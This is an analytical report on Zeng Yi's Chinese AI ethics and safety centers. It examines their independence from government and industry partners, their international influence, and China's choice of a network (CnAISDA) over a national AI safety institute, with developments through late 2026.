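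These posts can be seen as giving the center access to policymakers. According to Singer and colleagues, academics are often the main channel for policy ideas in China's system and frequently advise senior Communist Party leaders. A center of seven research fellows could publish for years without an official reading its work, but with Zeng on the national committees, the group can advise the people who draft the rules while they are still drafting them, when advice is usually most useful.

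The same posts also make Zeng an adviser to authorities whose policies the centers might want to assess. For example, Zeng is chief scientist of the AGILE Index, which rates China among other countries. If the Ethics Center critically reviewed the national committee documents that appear on its publication page, it would be reviewing its director's work, which would be awkward even without government pressure.

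These two readings are compatible. Committee discussions are mostly private, so it's hard for outsiders to weigh the readings or to tell how often Zeng argues with officials.

He evidently sees advising as compatible with neutrality. In 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge presented a joint statement that AI researchers should keep a neutral, responsible and long-term view and take part in policymaking. That is a reasonable ideal, but outsiders can judge whether the centers meet it only by what the centers publish.

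### Beijing-AISI's company partners

Beijing-AISI's profile lists six companies as strategic partners: Zhongke Wenge, RealAI, Trusfort, Ascend Innovation, Smartcloud Testing and Jingxi Zhigu. Another translation on the same website calls two of them Xindun Times and Shengteng Innovation, so a search for the English names can easily miss mentions of these companies.

Zhongke Wenge has the most obvious mixture of interests. Scientists from the Institute of Automation founded the company, which calls itself Wenge AI in English, in 2017. It develops its own large model, YaYi, and sells data analysis and decision-making software to businesses and government bodies. Tech Edition's *Chinese AI start-up partners with Cherrypicks to expand overseas* (2025) describes the company as backed by the institute. In June 2026 the company issued a prospectus for a stock market listing, which gives it a strong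 interest in its model's reputation.

The institute employs most of the people who built Beijing-AISI's safety benchmark, and it backs Wenge, whose YaYi model could score poorly on such a benchmark. Wang Lei of Wenge has also written a paper with Zeng and listed Beijing-AISI as an affiliation. These connections don't show that anyone has softened a result, but they would make a good score for YaYi from Beijing-AISI less convincing than the same score from a body without them.

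Partners that sell safety testing raise a different problem, because they could profit from Beijing-AISI's advice to the city. RealAI offers tools for checking and protecting AI systems, and Smartcloud Testing's name suggests a related business. If Beijing-AISI advised the city to require a type of test that one of its partners sells, the advice might be sound, but competitors would want to know who had suggested the requirement.

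The profile doesn't give the terms of these partnerships, which could involve payments, shared staff, free access to models or only a signed agreement. It doesn't mention conflict-of-interest rules either, though a two-paragraph profile normally wouldn't. Useful rules would bar anyone who owns shares in a partner, or receives income from it, from taking part in tests of its products, and would require each report to disclose the partnership next to the result.

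Zeng also has wider ties to industry. BrainCog lists him as deputy chair of the committee on AI governance and trustworthiness at China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance since 2021. The World Internet Conference report that he led in 2025 credits two people from Alibaba Cloud as members or contributors. Safety researchers can hardly avoid such contacts, because companies own most of the systems that need testing. The British and American safety institutes also rely on developers for access to models.

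### Why four bodies are not four voices

When several organisations reach the same conclusion, the agreement is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. Statisticians have a simple way to express this. If *n* sources are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they are worth about as much as this number of independent sources:

*n*(effective) = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

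If *ρ* is 0, four bodies count as four independent ones. They count as 1.6 if it is 0.5, and as 1.08 if it is 0.9. If *ρ* is 1, they all make the same mistakes and count as one. Nobody has measured *ρ* for Zeng's centers, but it is probably closer to 1 than to 0 because they have one director, a shared core of staff and many joint papers.

The Ethics Center's June 2023 essay *Avoiding catastrophic risks for healthy development of AI* is the extreme case. In it, Zeng defended the pause letter and a statement on extinction risk, both of which he had signed. His byline lists him as director of the Ethics Center, the Long-term Center and his laboratory at the Institute of Automation, and as a member of the national governance committee and a UNESCO expert group. The state newspaper Global Times also ran the essay, under another title.

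That byline lists three research organisations, but they share one author and one text, so *ρ* is 1 and the formula gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 1) = 1.

Joint papers are a less extreme case. The 2025 paper on superalignment also lists three of Zeng's organizations, but it has outside authors who could have objected to a weak argument. Such a paper can reasonably count as somewhat more than one person's opinion, but not as a separate endorsement from each organization listed.

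The same problem affects people who collect Chinese views on AI risk. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American non-profit that warns about superintelligent AI, presents 12 pieces of evidence that China is willing to cooperate. Zeng appears in four of them: as a leader of CnAISDA, as a speaker at the UN Security Council, as a signatory of the two 2023 statements and as a panellist in Washington. The memo names him each time, but a quick reader could still think these four items reflect a broader movement than they do.

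CnAISDA seems to count the group once. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* reports that CnAISDA's website listed eight member institutions, including the Institute of Automation, BAAI and Tsinghua University. Beijing-AISI was not among them. Whatever the reason for the omission, the member list is a better guide to the number of independent groups than a count of Zeng's titles.

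### Did Zeng sign for himself or for the centers?

Signing the pause letter put Zeng at odds with much of the Chinese industry. On 30 March 2023, leading Chinese technology companies said they did not want a pause or slowdown, according to China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023). The headline suggests that a state newspaper could publish an opinion in favour of a pause, so his signature is better evidence of independence from companies than from government.

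The statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority had even fewer Chinese supporters. More than 370 experts and executives had signed it by the end of May 2023, but only three were Chinese, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). They were Zeng and two Tsinghua University researchers, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan.

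Zeng's titles changed from one occasion to the next:

| Occasion | Date | How the source identifies Zeng |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk statement | May 2023 | Director of his laboratory at the Institute of Automation |
| Essay defending both statements | June 2023 | Director of his laboratory and both centers |
| Security Council briefing | July 2023 | Institute of Automation in the official record; Ethics Center director in the published text |
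| Three dialogues on AI safety | From October 2023 | Ethics Center director, with two other titles |
| China Daily interview | February 2026 | Researcher at the Institute of Automation |
| Panel on Capitol Hill | April 2026 | President of Beijing-AISI |

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* names neither the Ethics Center nor the Long-term Center, so he most likely signed it as an individual scientist. A week later, the Ethics Center published his defence of it under his titles at both centers. This connects the centers to his position to some extent, but a center can publish its director's opinions on its website without any of his colleagues agreeing to them. The list of signatories on *International Dialogues on AI Safety* gives his Ethics Center post, but signatories are ordinarily identified this way.

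The centers' joint survey on the pause letter, published in April 2023, is more telling. In it, they neither endorsed nor rejected the letter. In its account, the Ethics Center mentions that some Chinese professionals had signed, but not that Zeng was one of them. If he had already signed by then, the center should have told readers, because he had taken a side on the question he was asking them about.

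To their credit, the centers could publish a fair account of opinions that their director, Zeng, didn't share. This suggests some independence from him, but it also means that his signature is evidence about him and hardly any about the centers.

### The Security Council briefing

On 18 July 2023 Zeng spoke at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, invited under a rule that lets the Council hear outside experts. The record of the Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) identifies him only by his affiliation with the Institute of Automation, and he offered the Council "my personal view". China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke for the government at the same meeting.

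Zeng said AI could cause human extinction in the near term because people have no protection against systems that exploit human weaknesses without understanding life or death. It could also do so in the long term, he said, because nobody has given superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one could take decades. He asked the Council to consider an expert working group on AI for peace and security, and said people should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

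He was not speaking purely as a private person, however, since he described a tool that "we created" to compare the world's cultural heritage sites and "our preliminary research" on how people might live alongside superintelligence. The next day, the Ethics Center's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023) presented the briefing as the work of the center's director, and Global Times printed it too. The remarks seem to have been personal when he made them and to have become the center's material afterwards.

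Zeng's remarks were also fairly safe politically. Zhang thanked both outside speakers for their insights, and his own speech, as quoted in MIRI's memo, warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and called for people to keep the ability to press a stop button. Both he and Zeng wanted the United Nations to have a central role. Zeng went further by speaking of extinction, but his concern was in line with his government's.

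The government's stated positions have since moved closer to Zeng's. In November 2024 Xi Jinping publicly agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and in July 2026 he called for measures to prevent a loss of control over AI. Zeng had made both points earlier. He and other advisers may have helped persuade the leadership, or the leadership may have reached these views another way. Zeng's speeches are consistent with either explanation, so they are limited evidence about his independence.

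A difference over speed remains. In February 2026 Zeng told a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that it would be better to slow down than to rush towards superintelligence. China Daily published the interview in English. He also said that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent its reckless development, which could apply to China as much as to the United States. But he praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative in the interview and named no Chinese company or programme that should slow down.

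On 30 April 2026 he appeared on Senator Bernie Sanders's panel in Washington. In its account, I-AIIG this time introduced him as president of Beijing-AISI, which a city bureau supervises. He said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical way to do it. The bureau has not publicly objected to its institute's name appearing beside that claim.

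### Criticism closer to home

Publishing the conclusion that a particular Chinese rule is inadequate, or that a named Chinese model is unsafe, would take more independence than warning about superintelligence, which doesn't single anyone out. It is an open question whether any of the four centers has done this, and answering it would require reading their publications in both Chinese and English.

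Of the texts discussed here, the 2023 survey comes closest to criticizing the government. The centers reported that some participants thought "national investment should not be tilted towards large AI models", and that others saw no effective way to regulate the technology at its current speed. The first is a complaint about state spending, but the centers presented it as the participants' view and did not comment on it.

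ForesightSafety Bench and the AGILE Index are the best places to look for firmer evidence of independence, since ranking models or governments means placing some below others. A low score in a table would be some evidence. A paragraph explaining what a Chinese developer or ministry had done wrong and what it should change, or a bad result for a partner such as Zhongke Wenge, would be much stronger evidence.

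If a thorough search found no such criticism, that alone wouldn't prove that anyone had stopped the centers from publishing it. Zeng's group may agree with most of China's AI policy, some of which its director helped prepare. Its members may think they achieve more by raising objections in committee than in print, or may prefer building tests to writing about policy. Censorship and self-censorship are also possible, but distinguishing them from these other explanations would require a withdrawn report, a draft that changed after official review or an account from someone involved.

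## How much influence do the centers have apart from their founder's?

Beijing-AISI has some influence of its own, but there is little evidence that the other three bodies do. Zeng Yi seems to hold nearly all of the group's international posts personally. In February 2025, China presented a national counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its members included the Institute of Automation, where Zeng worked, but not Beijing-AISI, which he led.

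From outside, an appointment for Zeng can be hard to distinguish from a task for one of his centers, because he appears in both cases. One way to tell is to consider what would happen if he resigned from the center. The role belongs to the center if the next director would take it over, and to Zeng if he would keep it or the United Nations would look for another expert.

### Zeng's international posts

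Besides his posts on Chinese state committees, Zeng has held at least five international posts on AI. UNIDIR's undated biography lists the first four in the table, and *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) mentions the fifth.

| Body | Zeng's role | Whose seat is it? |
|---|---|---|
| UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI | Member | Apparently personal |
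| UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on AI Ethics | Expert | Apparently personal |
| World Health Organization group on AI for health | Expert | Apparently personal |
| UN Institute for Disarmament Research | Non-resident senior fellow | Personal |
| International AI Safety Report 2025 | Member of the expert advisory panel | Unclear, since a government may have nominated him |

The formal terms of these seats have not been found, so the last column is partly inferred. The biographies name Zeng himself as the member or expert and mention the centers only as places where he works. The disarmament fellowship is the clearest case of a personal seat, because a fellowship normally belongs to a researcher. It comes with a United Nations e-mail address, and his interests there include military AI and arms control, which the Ethics Center's research plan doesn't mention.

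The UNIDIR biography also lists Zeng as founding director of two networks, one on AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and one on defence AI and arms control. Anyone can found a network, so these titles are weaker evidence of influence than a seat awarded by an outside body.

The centers can still benefit from the positions Zeng holds personally. He meets officials who might later attend a workshop or answer a survey, and he hears early what international bodies plan to do. But a new director would have to build their own contacts.

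### What the centers received in their own names

Beijing-AISI has the best record of the four centers for influence apart from its founder's. Several bureaus of the Beijing government set it up on 3 September 2024, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Elmgren and Guest date the start of Zeng's leadership to mid-2024, so their date is either approximate or includes the preparations. The city's backing gives the institute a mandate that doesn't depend on an invitation to Zeng, but that mandate is only local.

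Elmgren and Guest report that the new institute hosted the UK AI Safety Institute for a meeting in October 2024. This is Beijing-AISI's most notable foreign contact in its own name. Their account is the only one found, and it doesn't include the agenda, the participants or any result. The British officials may have been interested in Beijing-AISI, or they may mainly have wanted to talk to Zeng, who had attended the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park a year earlier.

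According to Singer and colleagues, Singapore and BAAI collaborated on red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. A joint test requires staff and technical skill on both sides, whereas a meeting may need only a well-known host.

#### A role in drafting reports

Beijing-AISI's most substantial international work is for the World Internet Conference. In July 2025 the conference listed Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as leads of its AI safety programme. By March 2026, after a symposium in Beijing, it was describing Beijing-AISI as a co-organiser (World Internet Conference, 2026).

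At that symposium, more than 50 experts discussed the outline of a report on frontier AI, the most advanced systems. They included people from the OECD, UNESCO and the World Intellectual Property Organization, and from companies such as Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. The conference planned to publish a report in this series every year. A center could keep such a task after its founder left, because the work comes with a sponsor, a deadline and a place to publish.

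Zeng still had a central role. He chaired the symposium, presented the programme's plan for 2026 and was first author of the report that followed in November. He is dean of Beijing-AISI and also co-chairs the conference committee that runs the programme and gave Beijing-AISI the task.

The programme does bring in larger organisations. According to the World Internet Conference, staff from BAAI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, contributed to the programme's 2025 report. The conference's invitation may have mattered more to them than Beijing-AISI's name.

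#### A role in testing models

Beijing-AISI also tests AI models, though there is no sign that a regulator or developer commissioned those tests. Anyone with enough computing power can benchmark a publicly available model, but a tester has more influence if developers need its approval or seek out its results.

Other Chinese institutions have that kind of influence. Elmgren and Guest describe several in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. China's 2023 rules require companies to test generative AI services before offering them to the public and to submit them to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260, a committee of the national standards body, specifies the tests. CAICT has tested AI systems as a third party since 2018, and companies participate partly because a good score helps them win customers.

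There is less evidence that the other three centers have influence apart from their founder's. The Ethics Center has its partnership with Cambridge and is one of several partners behind a set of principles on AI and biodiversity. The city gave the Key Laboratory its title. No outside body is known to have given the Long-term Center a task.

### The contest over a national institute

The best test of the centers' influence came when several Chinese groups seemed to want the same national role. Elmgren and Guest wrote or co-wrote most of the English-language accounts of this contest, so those accounts aren't independent of one another. The main separate account is DigiChina's.

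Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023. Chinese interest became visible in June 2024, when Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher, spoke about a possible Chinese institute at BAAI's conference and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically.

On 19 June 2024, Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" on X and called it "complementary" to the institutes abroad. Elmgren and Guest doubt that the network was a real hub for Chinese work on safety, because its homepage had no Chinese version and only linked to existing work by its listed members. The site didn't name a founder, but they attribute the network to Zeng because he announced it and its web address resembles those of his other organisations.

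In July the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some observers took as a sign that the leadership might support an institute. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two prominent Tsinghua scientists, publicly argued for one the same month.

On 8 July, the governance research center of Shanghai AI Laboratory and a city center for information security testing launched the Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory, with support from two municipal agencies. Its aims included research on safety standards and technical tools for governance. Beijing-AISI followed about eight weeks later. Its English abbreviation made it sound like the local branch of a national institute or a future replacement for one.

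In September 2024 Zeng also showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to Singer and colleagues. The name is a literal translation of the Chinese name of the body that China unveiled five months later. A website with the same Chinese name was online by September, but it listed no people or organisations, according to DigiChina. No public evidence shows whether Zeng knew about the official plans, helped to choose the name or was promoting a separate network that the official one replaced.

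It is also unclear how formal the contest was. Singer and colleagues infer from new institutes, suggestive websites and rumours that groups "appeared to be making bids". There may never have been an application process or a shortlist. Beijing-AISI could have hoped to become the national institute, or chosen a fashionable abbreviation to help foreigners understand what it did.

### The October 2024 survey

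Elmgren and Guest published their survey while the contest was still undecided. They wanted to help foreign institutes decide whom to approach in China, so they looked for government-linked bodies doing similar work to the British and American institutes.

They searched in three ways:

- They reviewed selected English-language sources on AI safety and governance in China, including Concordia AI's publications.
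- They searched in Chinese on Google and Sogou for two possible translations of "AI safety institute", and for "AI safety" together with terms for testing, standards and international cooperation.
- They repeated the Chinese searches on government websites.

Elmgren and Guest included an institution only if it did technical research such as safety testing, set standards, or promoted cooperation. If this was a small part of its work, they wanted more than one example. They also required the institution to belong to the Chinese government or have close links to it, and they left out most academic and commercial research groups.

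Five institutions came out as the most promising:

| Institution | What it is | Recommended topic |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Evaluations |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institution | Technical research, evaluations and international cooperation |
| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Standards |
| I-AIIG | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | International cooperation |
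| BAAI | State-backed research institution | International cooperation |

None of Zeng's organizations was among the five. The survey's overview of all the institutions it covers doesn't list the Ethics Center, the Long-term Center or the Key Laboratory, though the Key Laboratory hadn't opened yet.

Elmgren and Guest cover Beijing-AISI, the Chinese AI Safety Network and the new Shanghai laboratory in a short chapter on other safety institutions. They thought all three might be hoping for official recognition as a national institute. They saw limited activity from such bodies so far but expected that some could become promising partners once better established.

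The survey is decent evidence that the two older centers had little standing as government counterparts in 2024. Two of its three searches were in Chinese, which would favour organisations discussed by Chinese officials and media over those known mainly abroad. But the rule on government links may have excluded the centers before anyone judged their work. The survey was also published within two months of Beijing-AISI's launch, too soon to be a fair test of that center, and no comparable survey from 2026 has been found.

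### Why China chose a network

CnAISDA debuted in Paris on 11 February 2025, at an event alongside an international AI summit. Its eight members were the Institute of Automation, BAAI, CAICT, Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is under the industry ministry. AI Safety in China groups them into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks.

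CnAISDA's listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua University, and Tsinghua's I-AIIG hosted the launch with the Qi Zhi Institute. CnAISDA's website listed ten experts without identifying a leader.

CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government. It doesn't test models itself, and in mid-2025 it didn't appear to have its own staff or budget. Britain had set up its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees.

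The government hasn't publicly said why it preferred a network, so the available explanations come from outside analysts. Based on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues' main explanation is that a network let the government avoid choosing a winner. Beijing and Shanghai had both created new bodies, Tsinghua had the best-known experts, and CAICT already had a testing programme. Promoting one of them would have disappointed the others, some of which answer to different ministries or city governments.

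A network also kept the government's options open. A single national institute with its own testers might have become a de facto regulator when leaders wanted AI companies to grow quickly. CnAISDA could join international discussions without imposing new duties on Chinese developers. The information industry center had little record in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been included to represent economic development or simply to provide administrative support.

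Canada, France and India had also set a precedent by spreading the work across existing organisations. Copying the British design may also have been unattractive. Three months before the launch, Elmgren and Guest wrote that a Chinese institute would need to look like a distinct contribution rather than an imitation of a Western idea.

These explanations are compatible, but the network may also have been the easiest option to agree on, because it needed no new building or director and apparently no new money.

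### Did Beijing-AISI lose?

Beijing-AISI didn't become the national institute or a member of the network, though it may not have sought either role. The new Shanghai laboratory didn't join the network either, so Beijing-AISI's absence is weaker evidence that it lacks influence. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing's Institute of Automation joined instead, each an older institution with ties to its city's new body. The organisers may have preferred established institutions to ones less than a year old.

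Membership gives the Institute of Automation standing as an institution, because it could keep its place and send another scientist to meetings if Zeng left. But the 2024 survey's overview of counterparts doesn't include the institute, and Zeng is the only person from it in Singer and colleagues' profiles of CnAISDA's notable builders. His reputation probably helped the institute get in, rather than the other way round. Membership also belongs to the whole institute, most of which has nothing to do with the Ethics Center.

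Zeng got a place in the national network, although Beijing-AISI as an institution didn't. His June network didn't become the official one, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by Singer and his colleagues, reports that he is among the experts on CnAISDA's website.

Zeng's apparent move to Renmin University, which wasn't one of CnAISDA's eight original members, could help show whether his place in the network belonged to him or to the Institute of Automation. If the network keeps him as an expert and the institute sends nobody else, the place was probably his. If another scientist from the institute replaces him, the institute has more standing in the network than its current representation suggests.

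The choice was about who should speak for China abroad, and Tsinghua had obvious advantages over a city institute, including Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. So the contest doesn't show that Chinese officials think poorly of Beijing-AISI's research.

### Can one well-connected person matter more?

Looking for the centers' separate influence may well miss how policy works. One trusted scientist, such as Zeng through his state committee posts, may reach decision-makers who would never read a large office's reports. Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA's impact to come mainly through the experts and institutions whose standing it raises.

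CnAISDA's creation supports this view, because the small group of experts who had pushed for it succeeded without needing a hundred employees. In 2024, Elmgren and Guest speculated about who might run a Chinese institute. They considered Yao a natural choice but also named Zeng, citing his record of international engagement rather than the size of any center.

Zeng's centers may work the same way. They give him a title, a few colleagues to prepare material and somewhere to publish. If these help him persuade a minister or a UN committee, the centers have been useful even if nobody remembers their names. A foreign government that wants to know what Chinese scientists think might reasonably prefer an hour with Zeng to a formal agreement with Beijing-AISI.

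This kind of influence has limits, though. A scientist can persuade a ministry to test advanced models, but testing them every few months takes engineers, computing power and access to the companies. Elmgren and Guest also argue that foreign partners benefit from a single Chinese counterpart with an official mandate, since it can consult other domestic bodies and follow a set procedure for involving senior officials. A personal contact is a poor substitute in an emergency if that person is travelling or has changed jobs.

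It's also hard to measure private influence. Singer and colleagues suggest only that CnAISDA's circle may have affected what Xi Jinping said about AI risks in 2025. Even if it did, it would be difficult to separate Zeng's contribution from Yao's, Xue Lan's or Fu's. The argument is a good reason to take Zeng seriously, but it doesn't show that the centers have more influence of their own, because officials who listen because of him would probably listen to him wherever he worked.

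### Developments up to late 2026

By the summer of 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory had become more visible in testing frontier models. It worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks. It also used the British institute's test software to analyze Chinese and foreign models, and published the results. AI Frontiers called this a significant step for Chinese testing but judged that CnAISDA had done little of substance so far.

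CnAISDA may be losing influence. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that the new organization will replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. If this one commentator's forecast is right, the Institute of Automation's membership of CnAISDA will matter less. None of Zeng's centers is known to have a role in the new organization.

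Zeng now appears at the World Internet Conference most often under Beijing-AISI's name. He spoke as the institute's dean at another of the conference's symposiums on 15 July 2026, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global governance*. He said that rich countries were much better prepared for AI risks than others and that the United Nations was uniquely suited to be the central platform for governing AI. Such appearances make the institute better known, but they don't show whether organisers would invite someone else from it.

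China and the United States discussed AI that September during consultations on economic and trade issues (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, China Daily, 2026). Days later they agreed to open a new official channel, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026).

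In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the AI dialogue with China had begun. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said they would take the dialogue further at a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen.

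No known public source gives Zeng, any of his centers or CnAISDA a role in this dialogue. The planned exchange on testing would suit Beijing-AISI, which has built a safety benchmark, but it would suit CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory at least as well. Technical experts may also be advising the Chinese side without publicity. The Treasury's prominent role on the American side and the earlier discussions within trade talks suggest that economic officials, rather than research institutes, are leading the dialogue for now.
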